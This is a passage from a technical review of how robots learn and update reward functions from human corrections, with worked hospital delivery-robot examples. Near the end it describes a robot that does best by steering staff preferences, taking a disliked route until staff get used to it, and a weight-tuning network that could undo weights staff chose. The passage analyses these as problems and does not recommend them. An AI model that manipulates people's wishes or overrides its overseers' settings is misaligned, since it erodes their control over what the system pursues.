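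$$\xi_{\text{corrected}} = \xi_{\text{planned}} + \mu A^{-1}U$$

where $U$ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring points, and $\mu$ sets how far the path bends. The weights then change by

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\right]$$

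where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose one feature is the mug's height above the table, added up along the path, and its weight is −0.5. The planned path has a total height of 12 and the corrected path has 8, a difference of 4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.4, to −0.9, and the next plan stays lower.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the noisily rational model, with an added penalty for the person's effort. In the full problem, the weights are a hidden part of the world, and planning around everything the robot might still learn about them takes too long for an arm in motion. They therefore keep only a single best guess of the weights, and the arm never acts just to learn more about them. The loop also needs a robot that plans with its reward rather than one that runs a frozen policy.

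Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person corrected two versions of the arm, one that learned from pushes and one that gave way and then returned to its path. People pushed the learning version less hard and for less time, and its path was closer to the one they were supposed to teach. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other version, but they didn't find it any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode and then do things correctly".

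The tasks were easier than ordinary use would be. The researchers chose the goal and showed every participant the desired path in advance. The arm's reward had only two features, its speed and whatever the person was supposed to correct, so the arm had little to infer about what a push was meant to change.

### Pushes about something the robot doesn't measure

A robot can only learn rewards in its *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions it can consider. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied what happens when the person wants something outside that set. They extended this work in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

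In one of their examples, an arm carries a mug at an angle and a person keeps turning it upright. The arm has a feature for the mug's distance from the table but none for its angle. Turning the mug also moves the arm up or down a little, so the arm changes the weight it gives to table distance after every push. Its path begins to oscillate, and the person has to correct that too. Keeping a range of candidate weights doesn't help, because they all apply to table distance and none of them is right.

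The remedy uses the effort that people put into a push. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, she could have got the same drop with much less force, so she probably wanted something else. Let $u$ be the actual push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot estimates

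$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of independent torques in a push (seven for this arm) and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. With $\lambda$ at 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives 3.5 if the smallest adequate push was 9, and about 0.4 if it was 1.

To turn this estimate into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. They then varied which features the robot had. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. When it didn't, the pushes still changed its other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things. From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, and scale the update:

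$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\left[\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\right]$$

If $p$ is 1, this is the original rule, and if $p$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. In the example with a feature difference of 4, a scaling factor of 0.1 cuts the weight change from 0.4 to 0.04.

Another 12 people corrected a learning arm in four tasks. The cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the arm either had the relevant feature or lacked it. Scaling the updates brought the arm's behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it lacked the feature, and made no measurable difference when it had the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with scaling, but they didn't think the arm understood them better or completed the task better. That makes sense, because an arm that ignores pushes meant to correct the cup's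 angle still tilts the cup.

### When the explanation is wrong

The same idea can be applied more thoroughly to demonstrations, because the robot has time to consider every combination of weights and $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the weights, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights. If no weights explain a demonstration well, the robot's belief settles on low values of $\beta$, which lets it detect that it hasn't inferred the intended reward.

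In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot learned the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was appropriately low.

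Two other cases went less well. With a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot could measure. By the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the feature clearly.

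A low $\beta$ can therefore mean that a feature's formula differs from what people mean by it, and a high $\beta$ can be a coincidence. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, or could ignore the correction. Ignoring it is riskier in a hospital. If nurses keep moving the delivery robot away from a doorway and it has no feature for doorways, it will discount every one of those corrections and keep blocking the door. The robot should at least log the corrections it can't explain, so that an engineer can see where they happen.

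### Teaching the missing feature

One push contains too little information to identify a missing feature, so in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2020) the robot asks for more data. The person gives it a few *feature traces*, guiding the arm each time from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot to stay clear of the space above a laptop, for example, she starts with the arm over the laptop and moves it away. A neural network learns a function whose value falls steadily along each trace, and the robot adds that function to its reward as a new feature.

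A trace with 50 recorded positions contains 1,225 ordered pairs, all of them about the missing feature, while a full demonstration mixes that feature with everything else the person cares about. In tests with a physical arm and a simulated user study, the method needed less data and generalised better than learning a whole reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the same idea to learning from demonstrations before deployment. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them.

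Traces can also be ambiguous, because dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead let the person move objects in a virtual scene. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved objects can explain the change.

Ngui and colleagues tested this on a table with a laptop to avoid and a cup next to it that didn't matter. With traces of the arm's movement, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them heavily penalised the area around both objects. With traces of the laptop being moved instead, one model learned something close to the right feature. That model relied on hand-written measurements of how each object relates to the gripper, and models that had to work out these relations themselves penalised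 too wide an area. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary users would edit scenes helpfully. For the delivery robot, an engineer could replay route A in a simulator, remove the patients on trolleys from the corridor and ask the nurses whether the trip is now acceptable.

It may be simpler to give the robot more features at the start. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people using assistive devices. They found that leaving out an outcome the user cared about sharply increased the errors in the learned preferences, while adding irrelevant outcomes increased them only modestly. They recommend keeping any feature that is moderately likely to matter. But extra features also give the robot more ways to misread a push. Ngui and colleagues cite earlier work by Bajcsy's group that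 reduced unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most.

### The seconds before a correction

Most methods compare the corrected path with the planned one and ignore what the robot did before the person stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the timing of the correction. They assume the robot's behaviour looked worse and worse to the person until the person intervened, so each moment before the correction counts as better than the next. They analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

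The corrected paths were particularly good evidence of where the person wanted the object to go, while the earlier moments were better for predicting when someone would step in. In tuning runs, a model trained on the earlier moments was off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for one trained on a moment-by-moment comparison of corrected and planned paths. Combining the two sources worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections the models hadn't seen.

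Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether they improve its behaviour. A steady decline is also a strong assumption. For example, a nurse who looks up from a chart and finds the robot beside her will stop it at once, regardless of what it did in the previous ten seconds.

### Noise, a missing feature or a changed mind

A correction that doesn't fit the robot's current estimate of the reward may be a mistake, a sign that the reward is missing a feature, or the first evidence that people want something new. It may also come from someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer people's preferences while they are still getting better at acting on them. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and settings and shows that guarantees are impossible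 in others.

A single correction usually can't settle which of these it is, but a record of many corrections often can:

| Cause | When and where corrections occur | How well the robot's weights explain them | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered, in no consistent direction | One set of weights explains most of them throughout | Average over more corrections |
| Missing feature | Wherever the unmeasured thing is present | No set explains them all, even within one week | Ask for traces or add a feature |
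| Changed mind | From a certain date onwards | One set fits before that date and another fits after it | Discount the older evidence |
| Person still learning | Mostly early, then less often | Later corrections fit better than earlier ones | Rely more on the later ones |

Bobu and colleagues warn that noise and a missing feature are especially hard to tell apart. A robot with many features can usually find weights that roughly explain any one correction, and it will treat the rest as noise. The missing feature becomes apparent only after many varied corrections, when no single set of weights explains them all.

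The dates of corrections help to identify a change. Suppose nurses overrode the delivery robot on 2 of 100 trips before a certain day and on 20 of the next 100. This record is about 13,000 times as likely under two separate override rates, 2% and 20%, as under a single rate of 11%. The engineer should discount that figure, because she could have split the record after any of the first 199 trips and would naturally pick the most striking split. Dividing by 199 to account for this still leaves a factor of about 64.

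The rise in overrides may reflect a change in the corridor rather than in what the staff want. If patients on trolleys arrived there that week, staff would override the robot more often even if they wanted the same things from it. The engineer would have to watch video of the overridden trips to tell which had changed. If overrides were just as common when the corridor was empty, the robot's reward probably needs a new weight.

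### How many corrections it takes

The update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use can change a robot's behavior after a single correction. Suppose a nurse sends the delivery robot along route B instead of A, which adds three minutes and removes three close passes. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on a minute goes from −1 to −0.7 and the weight on a close pass from −0.5 to −0.8. Route A now scores −5.2 and route B −4.9, so the robot switches to B. It would also switch if the nurse had only been keeping it away from a spill. Because the step size is the same for the first correction as for the thousandth, a long record of trips that nobody objected to doesn't reduce the effect of one misleading correction.

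A robot that updates a probability by Bayes' rule and assumes that wishes never change has the opposite problem. Suppose a nurse checks every trip and picks the right route 90% of the time. A correction from A to B is then nine times as likely if the staff want a weight of 2 as it is if they want 0.5, and an uncorrected trip along A is nine times as likely if they want 0.5. If the robot starts with even odds, it needs only seven uncorrected trips along A to put the probability of a weight of 2 below one in a million.

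Say the belief stands at one in a million when the infection-control rules change. Each correction multiplies the odds by nine, and the robot switches routes once the odds exceed 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of one in three. After five corrections the odds are

$$10^{-6} \times 9^5 \approx 0.06$$

and after six they are about 0.53. The robot therefore needs six corrections in a row to change its route. After a month without corrections, it would need more than a thousand.

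Now suppose the robot allows a 2% chance, before each correction, that the staff's wishes have changed in either direction. Its belief in the higher weight before the first correction is then about 2%, and never less, however long the quiet period was. The first correction raises the belief to about 16%. The chance of another change brings it to 17%, and the second correction raises it to 65%, so the robot switches to the higher weight after two corrections.

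Faster switching leads to more false alarms. If the staff still want 0.5, the nurse will sometimes send the robot the wrong way by mistake, and now and then she will do so several times running. The table shows how often that should happen at 40 trips a day, if her mistakes are independent and the robot switches only after an unbroken run of them:

| Chance of change the robot assumes before each trip | Corrections in a row needed to switch | How often that many mistakes occur in a row |
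|---|---|---|
| None (belief stands at one in a million) | 6 | Once in 1.1 million trips, or 76 years |
| 1 in 3,600, or about one change every 90 days | 4 | Once in 11,000 trips, or nine months |
| 2%, or about one change every 50 trips | 2 | Once in 110 trips, or under three days |

The middle row looks like the best choice for this hospital, since few hospitals change what they want every 50 trips. If nurses correct the robot only occasionally, much more could change between corrections, and 2% might be reasonable. Real mistakes also cluster. For example, a spill that closes the corridor for an hour could cause four sensible corrections in a row that have nothing to do with the weight.

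False alarms do little harm as long as somebody is watching the robot. In the 2% case, one correction back to route A lowers the belief to about 17%, and the robot returns to its old route. If nobody corrects it, the robot will keep taking B and lose 1.5 points a trip, or 60 a day.

### Forgetting old evidence

With only two candidate weights, the robot can allow for change by slightly raising the probability of the less likely one before each trip. If the weight could be any number, the robot has to decide how far back its evidence still applies. Adams and MacKay, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), do this by tracking the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. If changes are equally likely at any time, the chance of a drop is a constant $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average number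 of observations between changes. The 2% in the hospital example corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 50.

The robot keeps a probability for every possible run length, and for each one it estimates the weight using only the observations since the change that run length implies. When new corrections stop fitting the old estimate, short run lengths become more probable and older observations lose their influence. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes $\lambda$ as the setting that controls sensitivity, with a smaller value making the method detect a change sooner. In the hospital, a smaller value would also cause more false alarms.

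*Recency weighting* is simpler. The robot uses every observation but gives older ones less weight. For example, if the engineer counted each of the staff's ten answers from March as a quarter of an answer, three choices of B in a row, rather than 12, would change the robot's route.

Park and Collins use recency weighting in their simulations, but to account for changes in how a user's body responds to an assistive device, such as a powered exoskeleton. Their system chooses the device's settings. It learns how the settings affect the user's body and, from comparisons, how much the user values each effect. As the user adapts to the device, old measurements of the body's response become misleading. In the simulations, 95% of this adaptation happened over the first 200 trials, or about 400 minutes of use.

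The system gives more weight to measurements from a stage of adaptation similar to the current one. With one plausible group of settings, a measurement from trial 150 would have 96% of the weight of a new one at trial 200, and a measurement from trial 50 would have 11%. The user's rate of adaptation is unknown, so the system picks the schedule that best predicts measurements it has set aside. This worked nearly as well as using the true rate, and late in the trials it predicted the body's response better than a version that weighted all measurements equally.

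The user's reward stayed fixed throughout and the system never discounted an old preference, so the results don't show that recency weighting can follow a change in what people want. The schedule also relies on change slowing down over time. That fits how a body gets used to a device, but infection-control rules can change overnight after years of stability.

Discounting old preferences can weaken evidence that is still correct, just as further training on only the new answers can. A nurse might correct the robot only once a year about how to carry blood to an operating theatre. If the robot halves the weight of its evidence every month, her correction will count about one four-thousandth as much as a new one after a year.

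## Giving a trained robot a new reward without retraining it

Suppose the corrections have convinced the delivery robot's engineer that the staff now want a weight of 2 on close passes. If the policy is frozen, she has to train and test a new one, unless the original training prepared the policy for other rewards. How much she can change the reward without retraining depends on how that preparation worked.

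### Weights as an input

The simplest way to prepare the robot lets the engineer change the weights but not the features. During training, the software varies the weights, uses them to compute the reward, and gives them to the policy along with the sensor readings. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version in which a second network predicts a separate future total for each objective, and the current weights combine those predictions into the signal the policy learns from. After training, the delivery robot would take route A with $w$ at 0.5 and route B with $w$ at 2. The engineer would still need to find out that the staff want 2 and have the authority to enter it.

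*AMOR* (2025) applies this to a physical robot character that performs fast, difficult motions. Its developers could tune the weights after training to find ones that worked on the real robot, without retraining for each attempt.

A policy can also receive the weights and ignore them, and this may lower its average score only slightly. If $w$ varies evenly between 0 and 2 in testing, a delivery robot that responds to $w$ averages −6.25 a trip, and one that always takes B averages −7. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* checks for this problem by comparing its policies with one that never sees the weights. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports a related problem with using a weighted sum to steer a frozen policy towards requested routes. The weighted sum worked best only with the weight near 1. At large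 weights the robot's success rate recovered, but only because the robot had stopped following the request.

Some robots set their own reward weights. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network adjusts the weights, with a penalty for abrupt changes, while a four-legged robot carries a loose stack. These adjustments help the robot cope with a new speed or posture, but they don't respond to changes in what people want. In a hospital, the network could undo a weight the staff had chosen.

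### Predicting where the robot will go

A robot can accept new weights more directly if it stores feature totals instead of scores. If the delivery robot stores the minutes and close passes for routes A and B, it can rescore both routes for any $w$. *Successor features* extend this to every state and action. They are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the robot takes that action and then follows a particular policy. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the expected discounted reward.

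Somebody still has to choose the features before training. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid this by predicting which states the robot will visit. Their method, *forward-backward representations*, trains a family of policies $\pi_z$, each with its own *task vector* $z$, a short list of numbers. Let $M(s' \mid s,a,z)$ be the discounted number of future steps the robot should expect to spend in state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. Two learned maps approximate it:

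$$M(s' \mid s,a,z) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The *forward map* $F$ summarises where the robot is heading, and the *backward map* $B$ summarises how a state can be reached. Each outputs a list of numbers as long as $z$. The term $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from $s'$. Training uses no task reward. The software picks task vectors at random and adjusts the maps until the visits they predict at one step agree with those they predict at the next.

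When someone supplies a reward $r$, the expected total is the sum of the predicted visits times the reward in each state. The forward map doesn't depend on $s'$, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s,a,z)\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \frac{r(s_1)B(s_1) + \dots + r(s_N)B(s_N)}{N}$$

The new task vector $z_r$ is therefore an average over $N$ labelled states, which are states from the training data with the new reward attached. The robot puts $z_r$ into its policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted total:

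$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

A robot with continuous motor commands can't compare infinitely many actions, so another network learns to pick one. Touati and Ollivier prove that if both maps are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

### Three places and two numbers

Say a robot in a hospital hall can stay there, go to the ward or go to the storeroom, and that it remains in whichever room it enters. The discount factor is 0.5, so remaining somewhere forever counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 steps. The training data covers the three places equally, and the task vector has two numbers. By day, the hospital wants the robot in the storeroom slightly more than in the ward:

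| Place | Backward map $B$ | Reward $r$ | $r \times B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Ward | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Storeroom | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) |

The average of the last column is the task vector, (2/3, 1).

For the action of going to the ward, $F$ is (6, 0). That predicts 6 × 1 × 1/3 = 2 steps in the ward and none in the storeroom. For going to the storeroom, $F$ is (0, 6). If the robot stays in the hall for one more step, its future depends on what its policy does next, which is why $F$ needs $z$ as an input. With this vector, the robot would then leave for the storeroom, so $F$ is (0, 3). The three actions score

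$$\text{ward: } 6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 4, \qquad \text{storeroom: } 6 \times 1 = 6, \qquad \text{wait: } 3 \times 1 = 3$$

and the robot goes to the storeroom. At night the reward for being there drops to 1. The vector becomes (2/3, 1/3), the storeroom scores 2, and the robot goes to the ward instead. Neither map has changed.

### A simulated humanoid

Random task vectors rarely produce useful movement in a body that falls over easily. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a method called FB-CPR, which gave a simulated humanoid 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people moving. A separate network learned to tell the humanoid's movements from those in the clips, and policies received more reward when it couldn't.

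They then wrote 45 rewards for movements such as jumping or walking with raised arms. For comparison, they trained a separate policy from scratch for each reward with TD3, a standard algorithm, and kept the best of five runs. FB-CPR averaged 61% of these policies' scores, and a larger version reached 72%. Labeling the states, computing the vector and running a ten-second episode took about 12 seconds. A planner with a perfect model of the simulator scored about 18% higher than the smaller version but needed at least half an hour per episode.

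The TD3 specialists earned more reward, but their behaviour didn't look better. Fifty people compared videos of FB-CPR and TD3 and judged that both did the requested task about equally often. They found FB-CPR more human-like for 83% of the rewards and TD3 more human-like for 4%. The motion clips FB-CPR learned from evidently supplied something the written rewards left out. But imitation of people is also a fixed reward, and a user who would prefer an efficient gait that no human uses can't remove it by writing a new reward.

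FB-CPR did poorly on movements very different from those in its training clips, such as moving on the ground, and its falls sometimes looked unnatural. It also sensed only its own body, so it couldn't handle objects or find its way around.

### A real one

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to a Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained it in simulation on 40 motion-capture recordings totalling 2.4 hours, while varying friction, body mass and sensor noise. They also added fixed penalties for slipping feet, jerky commands and joints near their limits.

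A user writes a reward as a function of the robot's state, for example one that rewards the robot for staying still with its pelvis more than 60 centimetres off the ground. The software scores 400,000 states from the training experience, averages them into a vector of 256 numbers and passes the vector to the policy. Because the vector is an average, adding two rewards adds their vectors. Li and colleagues got the robot to walk backwards with its arms raised by combining a reward for each.

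On 24 rewards in simulation, the policy averaged 222 points out of a theoretical 500 per episode. A version with perfect information and unvaried physics, which couldn't have run on the real robot, averaged 299. On the G1 itself, the policy walked in the requested directions, crouched, sat and raised its arms, using the same network throughout. Li and colleagues didn't score those tests or train specialist policies on the same rewards, so we don't know how much worse the flexible policy performs on hardware than a specialist would.

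The comparison with a specialist tested how well each controller copied recorded movements. In simulation, BFM-Zero's average joint error on the training recordings was 1.08, against 2.24 for GMT, which was built for this task. GMT couldn't get up from the ground, which raised its average error considerably. On six motions, BFM-Zero's error averaged 1.14 on the real robot and 0.80 in simulation.

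The method can also fail on a reward as simple as standing still. Li and colleagues computed the vector for this reward repeatedly from different samples of states, and a few attempts did very badly. They suspect that the varied physics in the training data makes a small sample less reliable.

The policy family often contains a better policy than the one the averaging formula finds. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, started from the computed vector and searched for a better one without changing the networks. This improved scores by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. Their most reliable search method has to restart the robot from arbitrary states, which is practical only in a simulator. Li and colleagues used a similar search after attaching 4 kg to the G1's torso. When standing on one leg, the robot lost its balance and hit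 something within 5 seconds with the original vector, but stayed up for more than 15 seconds with the new one. A worn motor on the delivery robot might call for the same kind of search, with the reward unchanged.

### Carrying a reward over to new objects

A user may want to change what a reward refers to without writing a formula. *GIFT* keeps a learned reward fixed and changes the description of a new scene that the reward takes as input. A language model compares trips the user preferred with ordinary ones and writes the apparent intent, such as "pack art supplies". When an unfamiliar object appears, the model checks whether it serves the same purpose as an object from training. If so, the robot scores it as though it were the familiar object.

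For example, if the robot learned to pack a paintbrush, it should also pack modelling clay but not a toothbrush. A method that compares objects by appearance or name tends to get this wrong, because a toothbrush looks like a paintbrush and has a similar name. If the intent were instead "set aside painting supplies", the robot should leave the clay behind too.

*GIFT* tested its method on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward scored the trajectory a person would prefer above an alternative. The method beat the next best by 20% at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% at carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. One rival method used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the inferred intent itself seems to help. On a real seven-jointed arm, the method favoured the clay when packing art supplies and a phone when storing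 valuables.

*GIFT* could fix the hospital robot's failure to count close passes to patients on trolleys. If it inferred that the intent was to keep clear of people, a patient on a trolley would count the same as someone standing. The robot would first have to detect the trolleys, whereas the experiments supplied the descriptions of objects. *GIFT* also doesn't yet measure its confidence or decline to answer when an intent is unclear. It wouldn't help with the infection-control rules, which changed how much a close pass matters rather than what counts as one.

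### Editing the features in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* lets people correct the list of features itself. Its method, FLEX, responds to a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" with up to three edits. It can add a missing feature, distance from the laptop, using code that a language model writes. It can also broaden that feature to cover all electronics and remove features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. Demonstrations then set the weights, and the robot plans with the resulting reward.

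The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that starts with a long list and only removes them, and one that asks the language model for a complete new list in a single step. In seven small grid scenarios, they scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Four of the scenarios:

| Edits needed | Only adds | Only removes | Single step | FLEX |
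|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Broaden | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Add, broaden and remove | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The designers built the scenarios around FLEX's own operations, which favours it. A test with a simulated arm is closer to long-term use, because each of the five corrections started from the features left by the previous one. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up irrelevant features.

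Twelve people then typed corrections to make a simulated arm follow a preference they had been given. The arm was simulated because some of the rival methods moved it erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both rivals for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use. In a later test, FLEX again learned the intended reward from the participants' corrections combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

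FLEX uses words to decide which features matter, not how much they matter, so it would ignore the extra emphasis in "Stay even further away from the laptop". If a nurse told the delivery robot that close passes now matter four times as much, nothing would change unless she also demonstrated some trips. Removing features is also risky, because if the language model dropped distance from people during a quiet night shift, the robot would lose that part of its reward until somebody complained. FLEX also relies on common sense, which works less well for personal or unusual wishes.

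With *GIFT* and FLEX, the engineer does not have to teach the reward again, but the robot has to plan with the resulting reward. To use an edited reward, a frozen policy would need something like a forward-backward representation that already covers the objects involved.

### Rewards that don't fit in the vector

In the example with three places, $B$ is (0, 0) for the hall. Suppose the hospital installs a charger there and sets the reward for being in the hall at 10. Staying would now earn 20, but the task vector is still (2/3, 1), so the robot leaves for the storeroom and earns 6. Each further point of reward in the hall widens this gap by 2. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that, in general, the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

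A third number would fix the example. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in general, an exact representation that tracks states and actions needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. With fewer numbers, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted totals. A real robot has infinitely many states, so its vector always leaves out some information. Zheng and colleagues also found that training can fail to converge, because the maps and policies depend on each other. Their simpler variant, which learns the maps for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, scored 24% higher on average across ten simulated domains.

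A longer vector doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues varied the length of BFM-Zero's vector, the average reward score rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 273 with 256 and 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. On several tasks where the longest vector did badly, searching for better values restored performance, so the model had learned better policies than the ones the averaging formula selected.

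Fine detail tends to get lost. Touati and Ollivier found that their maps preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally. A delivery robot might learn which corridor to take but poorly handle the difference between passing a patient at 90 centimetres and at 110, even though the definition of a close pass depends on that difference.

Some goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. A hospital might want trips split evenly between routes A and B, so that neither corridor gets all the traffic. A reward per trip can make A better, B better or both equal, but it can't make an even split better than every other split. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) train policies that act partly at random, then search among them for one that suits such a goal.

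A new reward for a trained model also can't depend on anything the model doesn't represent. FB-CPR and BFM-Zero model only the robot's own body, so neither could apply the delivery robot's new weight on close passes, however many dimensions its vector had.

### How many labelled states

Nobody can label 400,000 states by hand, so the reward has to be a program or a learned model. The engineer could fit a reward to the staff's ten comparisons and use it to score the states, but any error in the fit would carry over into the vector.

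When the vector is computed as an average, the sample has to resemble the training data. In the daytime example, suppose the engineer labels the hall once, the ward twice and the storeroom once. The average becomes (1, 0.75), and the robot goes to the ward, though the storeroom is worth more. Sikchi and colleagues describe fitting the vector by linear regression instead, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this method. In this example, regression gives the right answer whatever the mix of labels, but it can't recover the reward for the hall.

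Rare events are harder to penalize because the sample may not include them. If a dangerous contact occurs in one state in 100,000, a sample of 400,000 states should contain about four examples. If it occurs in one in a million, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none, and a penalty for that contact would then have no effect on the vector.

The source of the states matters too. Li and colleagues got better walking when they labelled states from motion-capture recordings, and better turning and crouching when they labelled states from the robot's own training experience. Logs from a robot at work may be a poor source of training data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that forward-backward models trained on small or repetitive datasets overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and the delivery robot's logs are almost all trips along A. Jeen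 also found that noisy observations can make the backward map misidentify the task.

### Checking safety for rewards nobody has written yet

An engineer can test a frozen policy on the one reward it was trained for, but a policy that accepts any reward has no fixed list of behaviours to test. If the reward has one adjustable weight, she can run the delivery robot across the weight's whole range and see that the route changes only at a weight of 1. ANYmal-D's walking reward has 14 terms, so testing three settings for each would require about 4.8 million combinations. For a reward given as a vector of 256 numbers, testing a grid of values is infeasible.

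Testing random vectors could help estimate how often the robot behaves dangerously. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 of them to see how varied BFM-Zero's movements were, and the same test could be used to count falls or collisions. Even if none of the 1,000 led to anything dangerous, up to about 0.3% of random vectors still might, at 95% confidence. The rewards people write aren't random, so their vectors may be dangerous more often than that.

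Another option is to build safety into every policy in the family. BFM-Zero attempts this with fixed penalties, but they are only one term in what the policy maximises, so they discourage unsafe movement without ruling it out. They also protect the robot's body rather than the people around it. Without the penalties, the real robot became highly unstable, even though scores in simulation stayed about the same and in some cases improved. An engineer who relied on those scores would therefore have approved the dangerous version.

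There seems to be no established way to certify such a robot for rewards nobody has written yet. Until there is, a hospital would probably do best to approve a short list of task vectors, each tested on the real machine, and let staff switch among them. The robot should store the approved vectors rather than the rewards behind them, because the same reward can produce different vectors. When Li and colleagues used different samples of states to recompute the vector for raising the arms, the robot moved in visibly different ways, even though the reward was the same.

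## Deciding whose wishes count, and from what time

If a hospital lets staff switch the delivery robot between approved rewards, somebody has to decide which staff may do it. The hospital also needs a rule for which wish the robot should follow when the same people want different things at different times. Following the latest wish works well as long as the robot doesn't change what people want, but a robot that shares a corridor with them for months may well do so.

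Suppose the staff on one ward put a weight of 2 on close passes, so that route A scores −10 and route B scores −7, but after 20 trips along A they would get used to the robot and their weight would fall to 0.5. Those 20 trips would score 60 points less in total than 20 trips along B. After that, A would score −5.5, which is 1.5 better than B, so the robot would recover the loss in another 40 trips. At 40 trips a day, a robot that plans more than a day and a half ahead, and scores each trip by what the staff want at the time, does best by taking A even before the staff get used to it.

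### When the reward depends on the person's state of mind

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

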